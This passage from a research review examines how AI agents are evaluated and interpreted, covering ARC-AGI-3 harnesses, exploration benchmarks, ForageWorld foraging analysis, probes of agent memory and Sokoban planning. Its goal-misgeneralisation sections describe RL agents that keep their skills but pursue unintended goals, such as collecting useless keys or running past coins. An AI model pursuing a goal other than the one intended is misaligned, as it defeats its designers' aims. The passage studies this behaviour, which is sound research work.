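|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness adds 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low setting. Astra can evidently work out the hidden rules of almost all these games, so most of its failures with the Standard harness can't be due to not understanding them. It more likely fails because it loses its earlier reasoning and has to reconstruct the situation from its notes. The 0.50% result from March might also have understated what models could do, for the same reason.

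With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little. ARC Prize does not explain the drop, but it may be another effect of memory. A model without private reasoning may have to think in its reply, which the harness carries over to the next turn. A model that reasons briefly in private loses that reasoning and may leave less in its notes.

The agent's behaviour is easier to explain with the Standard harness, even though that agent is weaker, because everything Astra carries forward is text that an observer can read. ARC Prize found that the model wrote notes in its own compact shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which records a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. With the Provider Adapter, part of the agent's memory is hidden from everyone outside OpenAI. An outside observer, like someone who starts watching Bakker's maze at the third corridor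 cell, therefore can't see all the earlier information the agent may be using.

With good memory, Astra needed few actions. At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood a game plays it about as efficiently as a person. It had previously expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games.

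### Which part of the harness helps

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warned against reading too much into scores achieved with special harnesses. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. The Foundation concluded that the model could read the screen well enough, and that much of the improvement came from the harness designers' knowledge of particular games.

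That is a good reason to distrust a harness full of game-specific advice, but it applies less to one that only provides memory. Fox and colleagues, also at Duke, tested their log on all 25 public games with a prompt of about 30 lines. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% with the log. It had scored 0.50% on the private games, but those are harder, so the log accounts for only part of the difference.

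Fox and colleagues then removed tools one at a time. When GPT-5.5 could only read the log, it scored 23.1%, no better than the agent without a log. Keyword search raised the score to 27.2%, and running Python programs raised it to 38.3%. Writing and editing files added the last 2.9 points. The full history was therefore of little use until the agent could process it with code.

They also deleted the agent's own files after every turn. The score of the agent with the log hardly changed, at 40.7%, but the agent without it fell from 24.0% to 19.9% because it depended on its notes. When they reduced the amount of text the model could hold at once from 244,000 tokens (word fragments) to 64,000, the agent with the log did no worse, while the other agent got steadily worse.

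The log helped most in games where the current screen doesn't show everything that matters. In two games where the screen shows almost the whole puzzle, both agents did well. In a maze where the player moves two blocks at once, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without it averaged 34.2%. This fits Tao and colleagues' idea of a memory-improvable task, although the log also gave the agent a record to test its theories against.

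In the two-block maze, the agent wrote a program that predicted the effect of each move and searched it for routes of more than 50 actions. In another game, the agent replayed its recorded moves through its own simulator, compared the predicted screens with the real ones and corrected a rule. An experimenter can read these world models by opening a file, whereas Richens and colleagues had to recover an agent's model indirectly, by offering it bets. The file can't show whether the agent's next move depended on the model, but an experimenter could test that by changing one rule in the file and checking whether the agent changes its plan.

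### Exploring, and learning from repeated play

Paglieri and colleagues judged the models of 2024 to be bad at exploring. In one TextWorld task, the agent has to find a coin in a house. The models often wandered around instead of searching methodically, returning to rooms they had already searched and missing other parts of the house completely.

But those models saw only their last 16 observations. After 20 moves, an agent's history no longer showed that it had been in the first room, so forgetting may explain some of the wandering. To test this, an experimenter could give the model its full history, or a list of the rooms it had visited, and see whether it still went back to them.

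The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't isolate exploration either, because it combines the actions an agent takes to learn a level with those it takes to solve it. An agent that experiments for 20 moves and then wins in 10 gets the same score as one that acts on a wrong assumption about the solution and takes 30 moves to win.

Exploration is easier to see when the agent plays the same game several times. Suppose an agent has a familiar strategy that earns 10 points every game. An untried strategy has a one-in-four chance of earning 20 every game, and otherwise earns 5 every game. The new strategy earns 8.75 points on average, so with one game left the agent should use the familiar one. With ten games left, it should try the new strategy once and then keep whichever is better. Its expected total is 8.75 + 9 × (¼ × 20 + ¾ × 10) = 121.25 points, compared with 100 for never trying. An agent that expects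 many more games but never tries the new strategy therefore loses points on average.

Epoch AI built EBR-bench around this situation, using the card game Earthborne Rangers. A run normally consists of ten playthroughs, each covering the first five days of the game's campaign. When the agent's history gets too long, the harness compacts it, and the agent can keep specific information only by writing notes. Most models do about as well with compaction at 250,000 tokens as with a longer history. Epoch AI found that only Anthropic's Claude Fable models benefit significantly from a longer history.

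Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. The strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, so this is the most important decision in the game and an obvious one to experiment with. Epoch AI found that agents explored too few of the options and failed to get better at basic tactics. Over 30 playthroughs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly took less damage from the game's main form of attack than a random player would, but more than an expert. Epoch AI considers the lack of improvement in tactics the main limit on their scores.

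This looks inconsistent with Fox and colleagues' NetHack results, where agents with a log improved from one episode to the next. The log may explain the difference, since an agent that relies on notes keeps only what seemed important when it wrote them. But Fox and colleagues also used different models and repeated the same seed. On a repeated seed, knowing where the stairs were helps immediately, whereas learning better tactics is a credit assignment problem that a complete record doesn't solve.

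### Games the model has already read about

A model may have seen a game's solution during training, a problem known as contamination. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* is a benchmark of 25 text adventures by Infocom, the company that made Zork. It is meant to test long, self-directed exploration, in which the agent has to reason over a growing history. But these are famous games from the 1970s and 1980s with the same puzzles every time, and players have published complete solutions. A model that remembers the solution can finish a game without exploring it, and its moves may look just like those of a model that solved the puzzles itself.

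Paglieri and colleagues point out that all six of BALROG's games use procedural generation, which prevents this kind of memorising. A model can still benefit from having read about the game in general. If it knows which monsters are poisonous, for example, it can skip the experiments that an agent trained from scratch would have to make. This knowledge counts as contamination in a test of whether the agent can discover how an unfamiliar world works, but not in a test of how well it plays NetHack, since human players also read guides.

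ARC-AGI-3 is meant for the second question, and its designers had reason to worry that models had already seen similar puzzles in training. In earlier versions of the benchmark, each colour had a number. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of these versions, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's code. This is strong evidence that the model had seen such puzzles in training, but weaker evidence that its score depended on them.

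The Foundation therefore keeps 110 of the 135 new games private, and made them different from the 25 public ones. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and reserves the other 55 for its competition, because sending a game to a company's servers risks leaking it. A company could still train a model on thousands of games of its own in the same style. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper counts this as a form of overfitting, and private games can't entirely prevent it. GPT-6 Astra came out about six months after the public games, so practice on similar puzzles could account for some of its progress.

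Changing a familiar game is an easy way to check whether a model has memorised the solution. An experimenter could take a text adventure, move the lamp to another room and swap the effects of two objects. Unlike a model that explores, one that follows a remembered solution will go to the old room first. An unpublished game doesn't need this check, but the experimenter has to test people on it to find out how hard it is, as the Foundation did.

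## Recording and modelling what trained agents do

Animal researchers can't ask an animal what it wants, so they record what it does, divide the recording into types of behaviour, fit a statistical model to its choices, then change its surroundings and watch again. Researchers can study a trained agent the same way, for example by moving the lamp in a text adventure to see where the agent looks for it. Recording is much easier with an agent because software can log every observation and action.

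In one example from *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), a program divided a mouse's paths through a maze into water seeking, home seeking and exploration, and inferred a separate reward function for each. The inferred reward was highest near the water port during water seeking, and nearly uniform but lower near the port during exploration. Dividing the paths first keeps the model from averaging the mouse's rewards when it is thirsty with its rewards when it is exploring. But movement counts as water seeking only if it heads for the port, so the high reward there follows partly from the definition.

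*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a similar tool for language-model agents. The tool splits a log into observations, thoughts and actions, and a language model labels passages in the thoughts and actions with categories from a fixed list. Together, the labels form a profile of the agent's behaviour. Thoughts and actions need separate counts because agents don't always act on what they know.

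Ecology also offers a standard for judging choices, the marginal value theorem. It holds that a forager should leave a patch of dwindling food when staying would yield less per minute than the forager's long-run average, including travel time. Suppose a patch yields 8 berries in the first minute, then 4, 2 and 1, and the next patch is two minutes away. The forager does best by leaving after two minutes, which gives 12 berries every four minutes. If the next patch is six minutes away, it does better to stay for three minutes.

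*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) reports that recurrent agents in a three-dimensional task came close to optimal foraging when the optimum was calculated with discounting. An agent that discounts later reward has reason to stay longer in a patch, because travel delays its next reward. An observer who ignored discounting could mistake the longer stay for an error. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies the marginal value theorem to agents that learn a model of their environment.

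### ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to a task much too complicated to solve exactly. The environment, ForageWorld, is a modified version of Craftax. The arena has 96 × 96 squares, and the agent sees a 9 × 11 rectangle around itself, about 1% of the arena. It eats cows, which appear at fixed places and wander off. Eating the cows in one place empties it for a while, so the agent has to leave and come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators appear near the food and chase the agent when they see it. The agent also has to sleep, and can't move while it does. Each episode has a new arena and can last up to 100,000 steps, though even good agents usually die sooner.

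The agent's health, food, drink and energy determine its reward at each step:

$$R = 0.1 \times \big(1 + \text{sign}(\text{health}-5) + \text{sign}(\text{food}-5) + \text{sign}(\text{drink}-5) + \text{sign}(\text{energy}-5)\big)$$

Each sign is +1 if the quantity is above 5, half its maximum, and −1 if it is below. An agent with all four quantities above half earns 0.5 per step. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that reward is positive only in that case, but by their formula an agent still earns 0.3 with one quantity below half and 0.1 with two below half. Agents that behave very differently can therefore earn the same total. An agent that lives for 1,000 steps with all four quantities above half earns 500, as does an agent that lives for 5,000 steps with two below half.

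ForageWorld is partially observable and has long episodes, but its reward is not sparse. Although food is rare, the agent receives a reward or penalty on nearly every step. Training also discounts reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value and one 1,000 steps ahead for almost nothing. Results from ForageWorld therefore provide little evidence about how agents behave when they must act for thousands of steps without feedback.

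The researchers trained agents with PPO and a recurrent network with 512 memory units for 3 billion steps. They then froze the networks, placed the agents in new arenas, and logged more than 30 variables at each step, along with each network's hidden state.

In a new arena, the agents first walked in widening loops around their starting point. Later they took direct routes back to patches they had found, but also kept exploring. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare the loops to the search paths of ants and bees, but they base the comparison on how the paths look. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much earlier.

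A clustering program also divided the paths into short-, medium- and long-range movement, using step length and turning angle but no information about what the agent was doing. Short-range movement mostly occurred near food, and medium-range movement often coincided with predators. The types are therefore meaningful, but an observer still can't tell from the clusters whether the agent was fleeing from a predator or just looking around.

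### Which patch the agent goes back to

To find out why agents return to some patches and not others, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses a patch, and let x₁, x₂ and so on describe its history with that patch. The regression finds the coefficients β that best fit the recorded choices in the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \dots$$

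The researchers treated each choice as made 50 steps before the agent ate at a patch, and used 7,978 choices by five agents. The last column below shows how much the odds of choosing a patch change when a variable rises by one unit. Judging by the standard errors, one unit is probably one standard deviation.

| Agent's history with the patch | Coefficient | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 | −45% |
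| Cows seen there | +0.531 | +70% |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its own position | +0.095 | +10% |
| Rate of predator encounters | −0.093 | −9% |
| Rate of eating | −0.080 | −8% |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | −6% |
| Rate of drinking | +0.007 | No clear effect |

The agents mostly returned to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. Other factors had much smaller effects. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent more time, but the coefficient is negative. The researchers conclude that the agents used memory to weigh several considerations at once.

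Simpler behaviour could also produce the two largest coefficients. The regression does not include distance, and recently left patches are usually close by, so an apparent preference for them could be a preference for nearby patches. The data also include only choices that ended in a meal. An agent that wandered at random would seem to prefer patches with more cows because it would eat there more often. Fitting the same regression to data from a simulated random wanderer would show how much of the effect random movement can explain.

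The model also predicts individual choices poorly. From its published log-likelihood of −5,019, we calculate that it assigned a geometric mean probability of 0.53 to the choices the agents made, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. The coefficients describe a real average tendency, but using them to predict an agent's next destination would be only slightly better than guessing.

### An abrupt change during training

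Early in training, the agents often stayed near their starting point and waited for food to come to them. Around 20,000 training iterations, or 1.3 billion steps, they abruptly began to travel farther, trade off food against water more strategically and make many more tools. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret these changes as the emergence of higher-level strategies, which the reward curve shows only partly.

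But they also list iteration 20,000 as the standard point for pruning, which removes weak connections from the network until about 90% are gone. The timing may be a coincidence, since they chose it because the agents were performing reasonably well by then. They also report that pruning left behaviour substantially unchanged, but their evidence is performance curves, which they themselves argue can hide changes in behaviour. Repeating the measurements on an unpruned agent would show whether the change happens without pruning.

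### A map that needed extra training

Simmons-Edler and colleagues then tested whether the agents keep track of where they are. They trained a probe, a simple linear model, on the first 75% of each episode to predict the agent's position from its network's hidden state, and tested it on the rest. The probe predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future.

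The agent moves at most one square per step, so its current position already reveals a lot about where it will be in 50 steps. An agent at the eastern wall, for example, can't go any farther east. The researchers regard the future positions predicted from the hidden state as evidence of planning, but they calculated the chance level from the agent's average displacement. That baseline does not rule out that the predictions come from the current position. A stricter test would predict the future position from the current position and heading, then measure how much the hidden state improves that prediction.

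A more serious problem is that the agents were also trained to predict their own coordinates relative to the start, an auxiliary objective added to maximising reward. When the researchers removed this objective, the probe did no better than chance. This weakens their claim that planning-like behaviour arose "purely through emergent dynamics", because although the agents had no built-in planner, the map that the probe found did not emerge from learning to survive.

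Without the auxiliary objective, the agents did worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns hardly changed. They may have stored their position in a form that a linear probe can't read, or they may have found their way without tracking it. Their behaviour is consistent with both possibilities, so changing the network's activity directly would be a better test.

### Goals that show only when the environment changes

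In the T-maze, an agent that follows the sign and an agent that seeks the reward behave the same as long as the sign is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built games where two possible goals coincided during training, then separated the goals. They use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a changed environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. They trained agents without memory, using PPO on 100,000 generated levels.

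| Game | In training | In the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Agent usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Agent went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

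In the game with keys and chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. When keys are scarce, it makes sense to collect every one. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it found them more often than it earned reward. If so, sparse reward makes this kind of failure more likely, since an agent can learn more easily from the steps towards a rare reward than from the reward itself.

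An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level may have learned to move right or to reach the wall there. To distinguish between these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and these values did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from them would have concluded that it was to reach the wall, and would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

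Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end collected it more often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin did have some influence. "Moves right" is therefore a good but incomplete summary of the behaviour.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduces the preference for the gem in a simpler 5 × 5 maze. Even a random agent usually reaches one of the objects in time in this maze, so reaching one is weak evidence of skill. The paper therefore measures ability separately from preference.

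### How many training levels have to differ

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to run past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) divide levels into those where pursuing the substitute goal is also best for the true goal, and "distinguishing" levels, where pursuing it can reduce the agent's reward. They explain why training can fail to correct the agent when only a small proportion of levels are distinguishing. Suppose the reward for each level is between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that perfectly pursues the substitute goal then loses at most 0.01 on average.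 If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may never correct the agent, and a researcher looking at the reward curve would have little chance of noticing.

In two of the three grid worlds, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, while in the third, 1% was enough. The researchers then tried choosing training levels by regret, which is the best possible reward on a level minus what the agent earns there. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is somewhere else, so the program gives it more levels like that.

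An ideal version of this method provably prevents goal misgeneralisation. The strongest practical version worked in all three grid worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it had to be given the best possible reward for each level. When the program had to estimate this from the agent's past results, the method was less reliable, and in keys and chests one version did worse than standard training. The agent rarely earned a high reward by chance on the distinguishing levels, so its past results were a poor guide to the best possible reward. The same problem is likely wherever reward is sparse.

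### Predicting the goal from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Twelve had a single goal, and the other 96 had a second stage of training with a goal that could differ from the first in colour, shape or both. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

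The agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been inconsistent. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent and predicting choices from the difference between the two objects' scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The preferences were therefore largely consistent, even though the training reward did not require this.

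Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, whereas the agent trained by Langosco and colleagues chose by colour. Both groups used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, so that design alone can't explain the difference. The choice of objects may matter, since a thin line and a gem differ in more than shape.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from the training history. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the goal is worth 4. An agent trained to reach a red cross ends up with red worth 2 and cross worth 2. If its goal then changes to a red ring, red already supplies 2 of the 4, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to ring, leaving red at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1. The model predicts that this agent, given a blue cross and a blue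 ring, will choose the cross in 73% of the cases where it reaches either, although its latest goal was a ring.

Brown and Young found both effects in their agents. Preferences from the first stage persisted, and a feature shared by both goals held back learning about the new one. They fitted their full model, which lets some features be easier to learn than others, only to single-stage agents, and it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order may matter less than the example suggests. They trained one agent per history and used only one algorithm and network design, so it is unclear how well the model works elsewhere.

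### Narrowing down the explanations

Several explanations for the CoinRun agent's behaviour remain even with the permeable wall. The agent always started on the left, so it might be moving away from its starting point or continuing in the direction it set out. An experimenter could start it at the right-hand end, with the coin on its left, and see which way it goes. Such changes can only separate explanations that predict different behaviour, and the proofs about inferring goals show that some explanations predict the same behaviour whatever the change.

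A changed environment can also break the agent's skills, and if the agent then wanders aimlessly, we learn little about its goal. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of a path. Either the agent is heading for some square, or it reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. In a 20 × 20 grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. They had scripted these paths, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

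Similar changes could settle some open questions about ForageWorld. Simmons-Edler and colleagues couldn't log the exact positions of trees, rocks and lakes, so they couldn't study in detail whether agents navigate by landmarks. An experimenter could move a sleeping agent 20 squares east and watch it try to return to a known patch. An agent that tracks its position only by its own movements would end up about 20 squares too far east, while one that recognises landmarks could correct its course. To test whether the agent goes to the patch for food, the experimenter could repeat the trip with its food level set to the maximum. If the agent went there just as directly, hunger would be an unlikely explanation.

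## Reading beliefs, maps and plans from an agent's network

Some explanations of an agent's behaviour differ only in what the agent remembers or intends, and changing its surroundings may not show which explanation is correct. Researchers can also look for memories and plans in the activity of the trained network, all of which they can record.

### Probes and interventions

The usual tool is a probe, like the one that Simmons-Edler and colleagues used to read an agent's position in ForageWorld. Let g be the list of numbers that describes the network's activity at one moment. A linear probe has a list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k, such as "left" or "right", and calculates

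$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g$$

by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading. Researchers fit the weights to some recorded episodes and test them on others, without changing the agent's network.

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the agent uses it. If an agent in the T-maze always turns left but its memory still holds a trace of the sign, a probe could read the sign perfectly at the junction even though the sign has no effect on the turn. A complex probe may also compute the answer from pieces of information that the agent never combines. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and compare them with probes trained on the raw observations or on an untrained network.

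A causal intervention tests whether the agent uses the information. The experimenter edits the network's activity when the agent is at the junction, so that the probe's output changes from "left" to "right", then checks whether the agent turns right. Any large edit might change behaviour by disrupting the network, so a good control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. If the original edit has no effect, the agent may not use the information, or the network may contain another copy of it elsewhere.

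### Beliefs in recurrent networks

In a small task, researchers can calculate the exact belief state and compare it with a network's memory. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, did this for Bakker's T-maze with a corridor length of 50. They trained five types of recurrent network with a version of DQN and measured the mutual information between memory and belief, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

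The maze has 102 states before the agent enters an arm, so the agent's memory can contain at most log₂(102), or about 6.67 bits, of information about the belief. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. Across networks and stages of training, agents with more of this information also tended to earn more reward (correlation 0.82). In a corridor twice as long, the correlation was 0.53.

Of those 6.67 bits, the agent's position accounts for 5.67, since there are 51 positions, and the side of the treasure accounts for only one. An agent that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the sign would reach 85% of the maximum and still have to guess which way to turn at the junction. The agent doesn't need its exact position to choose well, but it was trained to estimate discounted reward, which depends on the distance left to walk. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating future reward generally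 takes more information than acting well.

They also added variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward. As training went on, the memory held more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best possible score, so the network can keep changing while reward is flat at its maximum, as well as while it is flat at zero.

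In the ordinary T-maze, the agent can always be certain of the state, so its belief never involves intermediate probabilities. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used tasks that do involve them, based on experiments in which a mouse smells an odour and usually receives a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, the drop fails to arrive in 10% of trials, so the probability that a drop is coming is 0.9 right after the odour. If no drop has come by the time half of them would have arrived, the probability has fallen to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If none has come after 2.8 seconds, it is zero.

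The networks only had to predict future reward and did not choose actions. After training, a linear readout of their activity explained 67% of the variation in the exact beliefs, and 61% in the version of the task where the reward always arrives. Before training, the same readout explained 41% and 38%. Even a random recurrent network's activity depends on its recent inputs, and with enough units a fitted readout can combine that activity into almost any signal. A readout's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for an untrained network.

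Hennig and colleagues found that how the activity changed over time distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably. An exact belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. Every trained network with 50 units showed the same difference, while the untrained ones did not.

They also trained networks with only two units. These predicted reward accurately, but their activity matched the beliefs much less closely. A network can therefore perform its task well without representing the full belief state.

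### Maps in agents that cannot see

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to walk to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents had no vision and received only the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading, so they had to find walls by bumping into them. Each step moved them 25 centimetres or turned them 10 degrees, and an episode could last up to 2,000 steps. The agents earned reward for progress towards the goal, so reward was not sparse.

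In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time, mostly by following walls. Agents without memory almost always failed. Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agents' memory mattered by rebuilding it at each step from only the most recent observations. Performance improved as they included more observations, up to about 1,000 steps, which is direct evidence that the agents used old information.

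The researchers then copied an agent's memory at the end of a walk into a second agent, which had to make the same walk. The first agents averaged 62.9% and the second agents 85.0% on a measure that combines success with the directness of the path. The second agents took shortcuts through places the first had never visited and did equally well in the opposite direction, neither of which a memorised list of moves would allow.

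The copied memory probably explains only part of the improvement. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored only about 13 points lower than those with a copied one, at about 72%. The other nine points of the improvement must have a different cause, perhaps a difference in training. The transplant also shows how another trained network can use the memory, but the original agent may have used it differently.

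Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area that both it and the true plan marked as open floor by the area that either marked. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for drawings from the memory of an untrained network led along the same path. The decoder could fill in some of the plan from what it had learned about houses in general, for example by drawing a second wall parallel to one the agent had touched.

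Unlike the ForageWorld agents, whose map disappeared without extra training on their own coordinates, these agents formed maps when trained only on reward. But they were told their position at every step, so they only had to remember the layout. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents given a depth camera, and suspect that a map develops only when the task has no easier solution. If so, we can't assume that an agent with good vision has a map just because a blind one does.

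### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Solving Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like planning in a POMDP over a finite horizon. But the player sees the whole board, and every move has a predictable result.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in component for simulating the future. They say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

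The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. The network updates its memory three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each update a tick.

They guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares, and trained probes for two of these: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each fact has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The correct answers come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode.

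A probe given only the 32 numbers for one square predicted both facts far better than a probe given the raw board. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares to the first probe's input helped very little. The network therefore stores its predictions about each square at the matching place in its memory.

The readings, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Several routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, a route is impossible at first and then changes to a longer one that works.

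Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet. With three options per step and a ten-step solution, a search from the start alone may have to consider 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, while two five-step searches consider at most 2 × 3⁵, or 486. The network doesn't necessarily list sequences in this way.

The plans also improve with thinking time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the probes' readings matched its later moves better as the ticks went by. The researchers also measured how many more puzzles the agent solved with these five thinking steps at 50 points during training. The agent benefited reliably only once the probes could read its plans well. This fits the idea that the agent uses the plans, although many abilities improve together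 during training.

### Changing the plan

The strongest evidence comes from interventions. Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a longer one, where the agent normally takes the short route. They then edited the memory for chosen squares by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here g is the memory for the square at position (x, y). Each edit added the weights for "never" to the memory for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the memory for one square at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 puzzles of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

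| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in some cases, though their results varied a lot, so disruption alone can sometimes push the agent off the short route. Edits using the probe's weights still worked much better. These edits specified only the beginning of the long route, and the agent had to work out the rest. In the published examples, the decoded plan and the agent's behaviour both switched to the long route.

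These results are good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a decoded route improves. A network that extends paths and erases any that hit a wall could produce the same examples. Whether that counts as evaluation depends on how strictly we define the word.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partially explains how a network of the same type does this. The researchers found that particular channels, each holding one number per square, store the direction in which the agent will push a box from that square. The connections between channels encode how each action changes a position, and they extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles receive negative values, which may explain why blocked routes disappear.

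This agrees with the main findings of Bush and colleagues, but the two groups share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so the agreement is not fully independent. Taufeeque and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "planning-like algorithm" and describe the connections as part of a learned transition model. The agent is therefore "model-free" only in the sense that nobody built a model into it. Richens and colleagues recovered such models from an agent's choices but could not tell whether the agent used them to plan. Analysing the network can help answer that question.

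Knowing about the plan can also change how we interpret behaviour. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and becomes longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a puzzle. During those steps, the agent often paces in cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that pacing gives the network more time to compute, and that training rewards it for this. Someone who only watched the agent would probably count these moves as mistakes.

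Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in one other game, a small version of Pac-Man, and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban. They leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. A network laid out like the board is particularly suited to a game where each square affects only its neighbours, and this layout makes the plan easier to find.

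### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for maps and plans in OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a text drawing of a whole maze, between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 cells, and wrote out its reasoning before choosing each move. The researchers recorded the model's activity just before and just after the reasoning.

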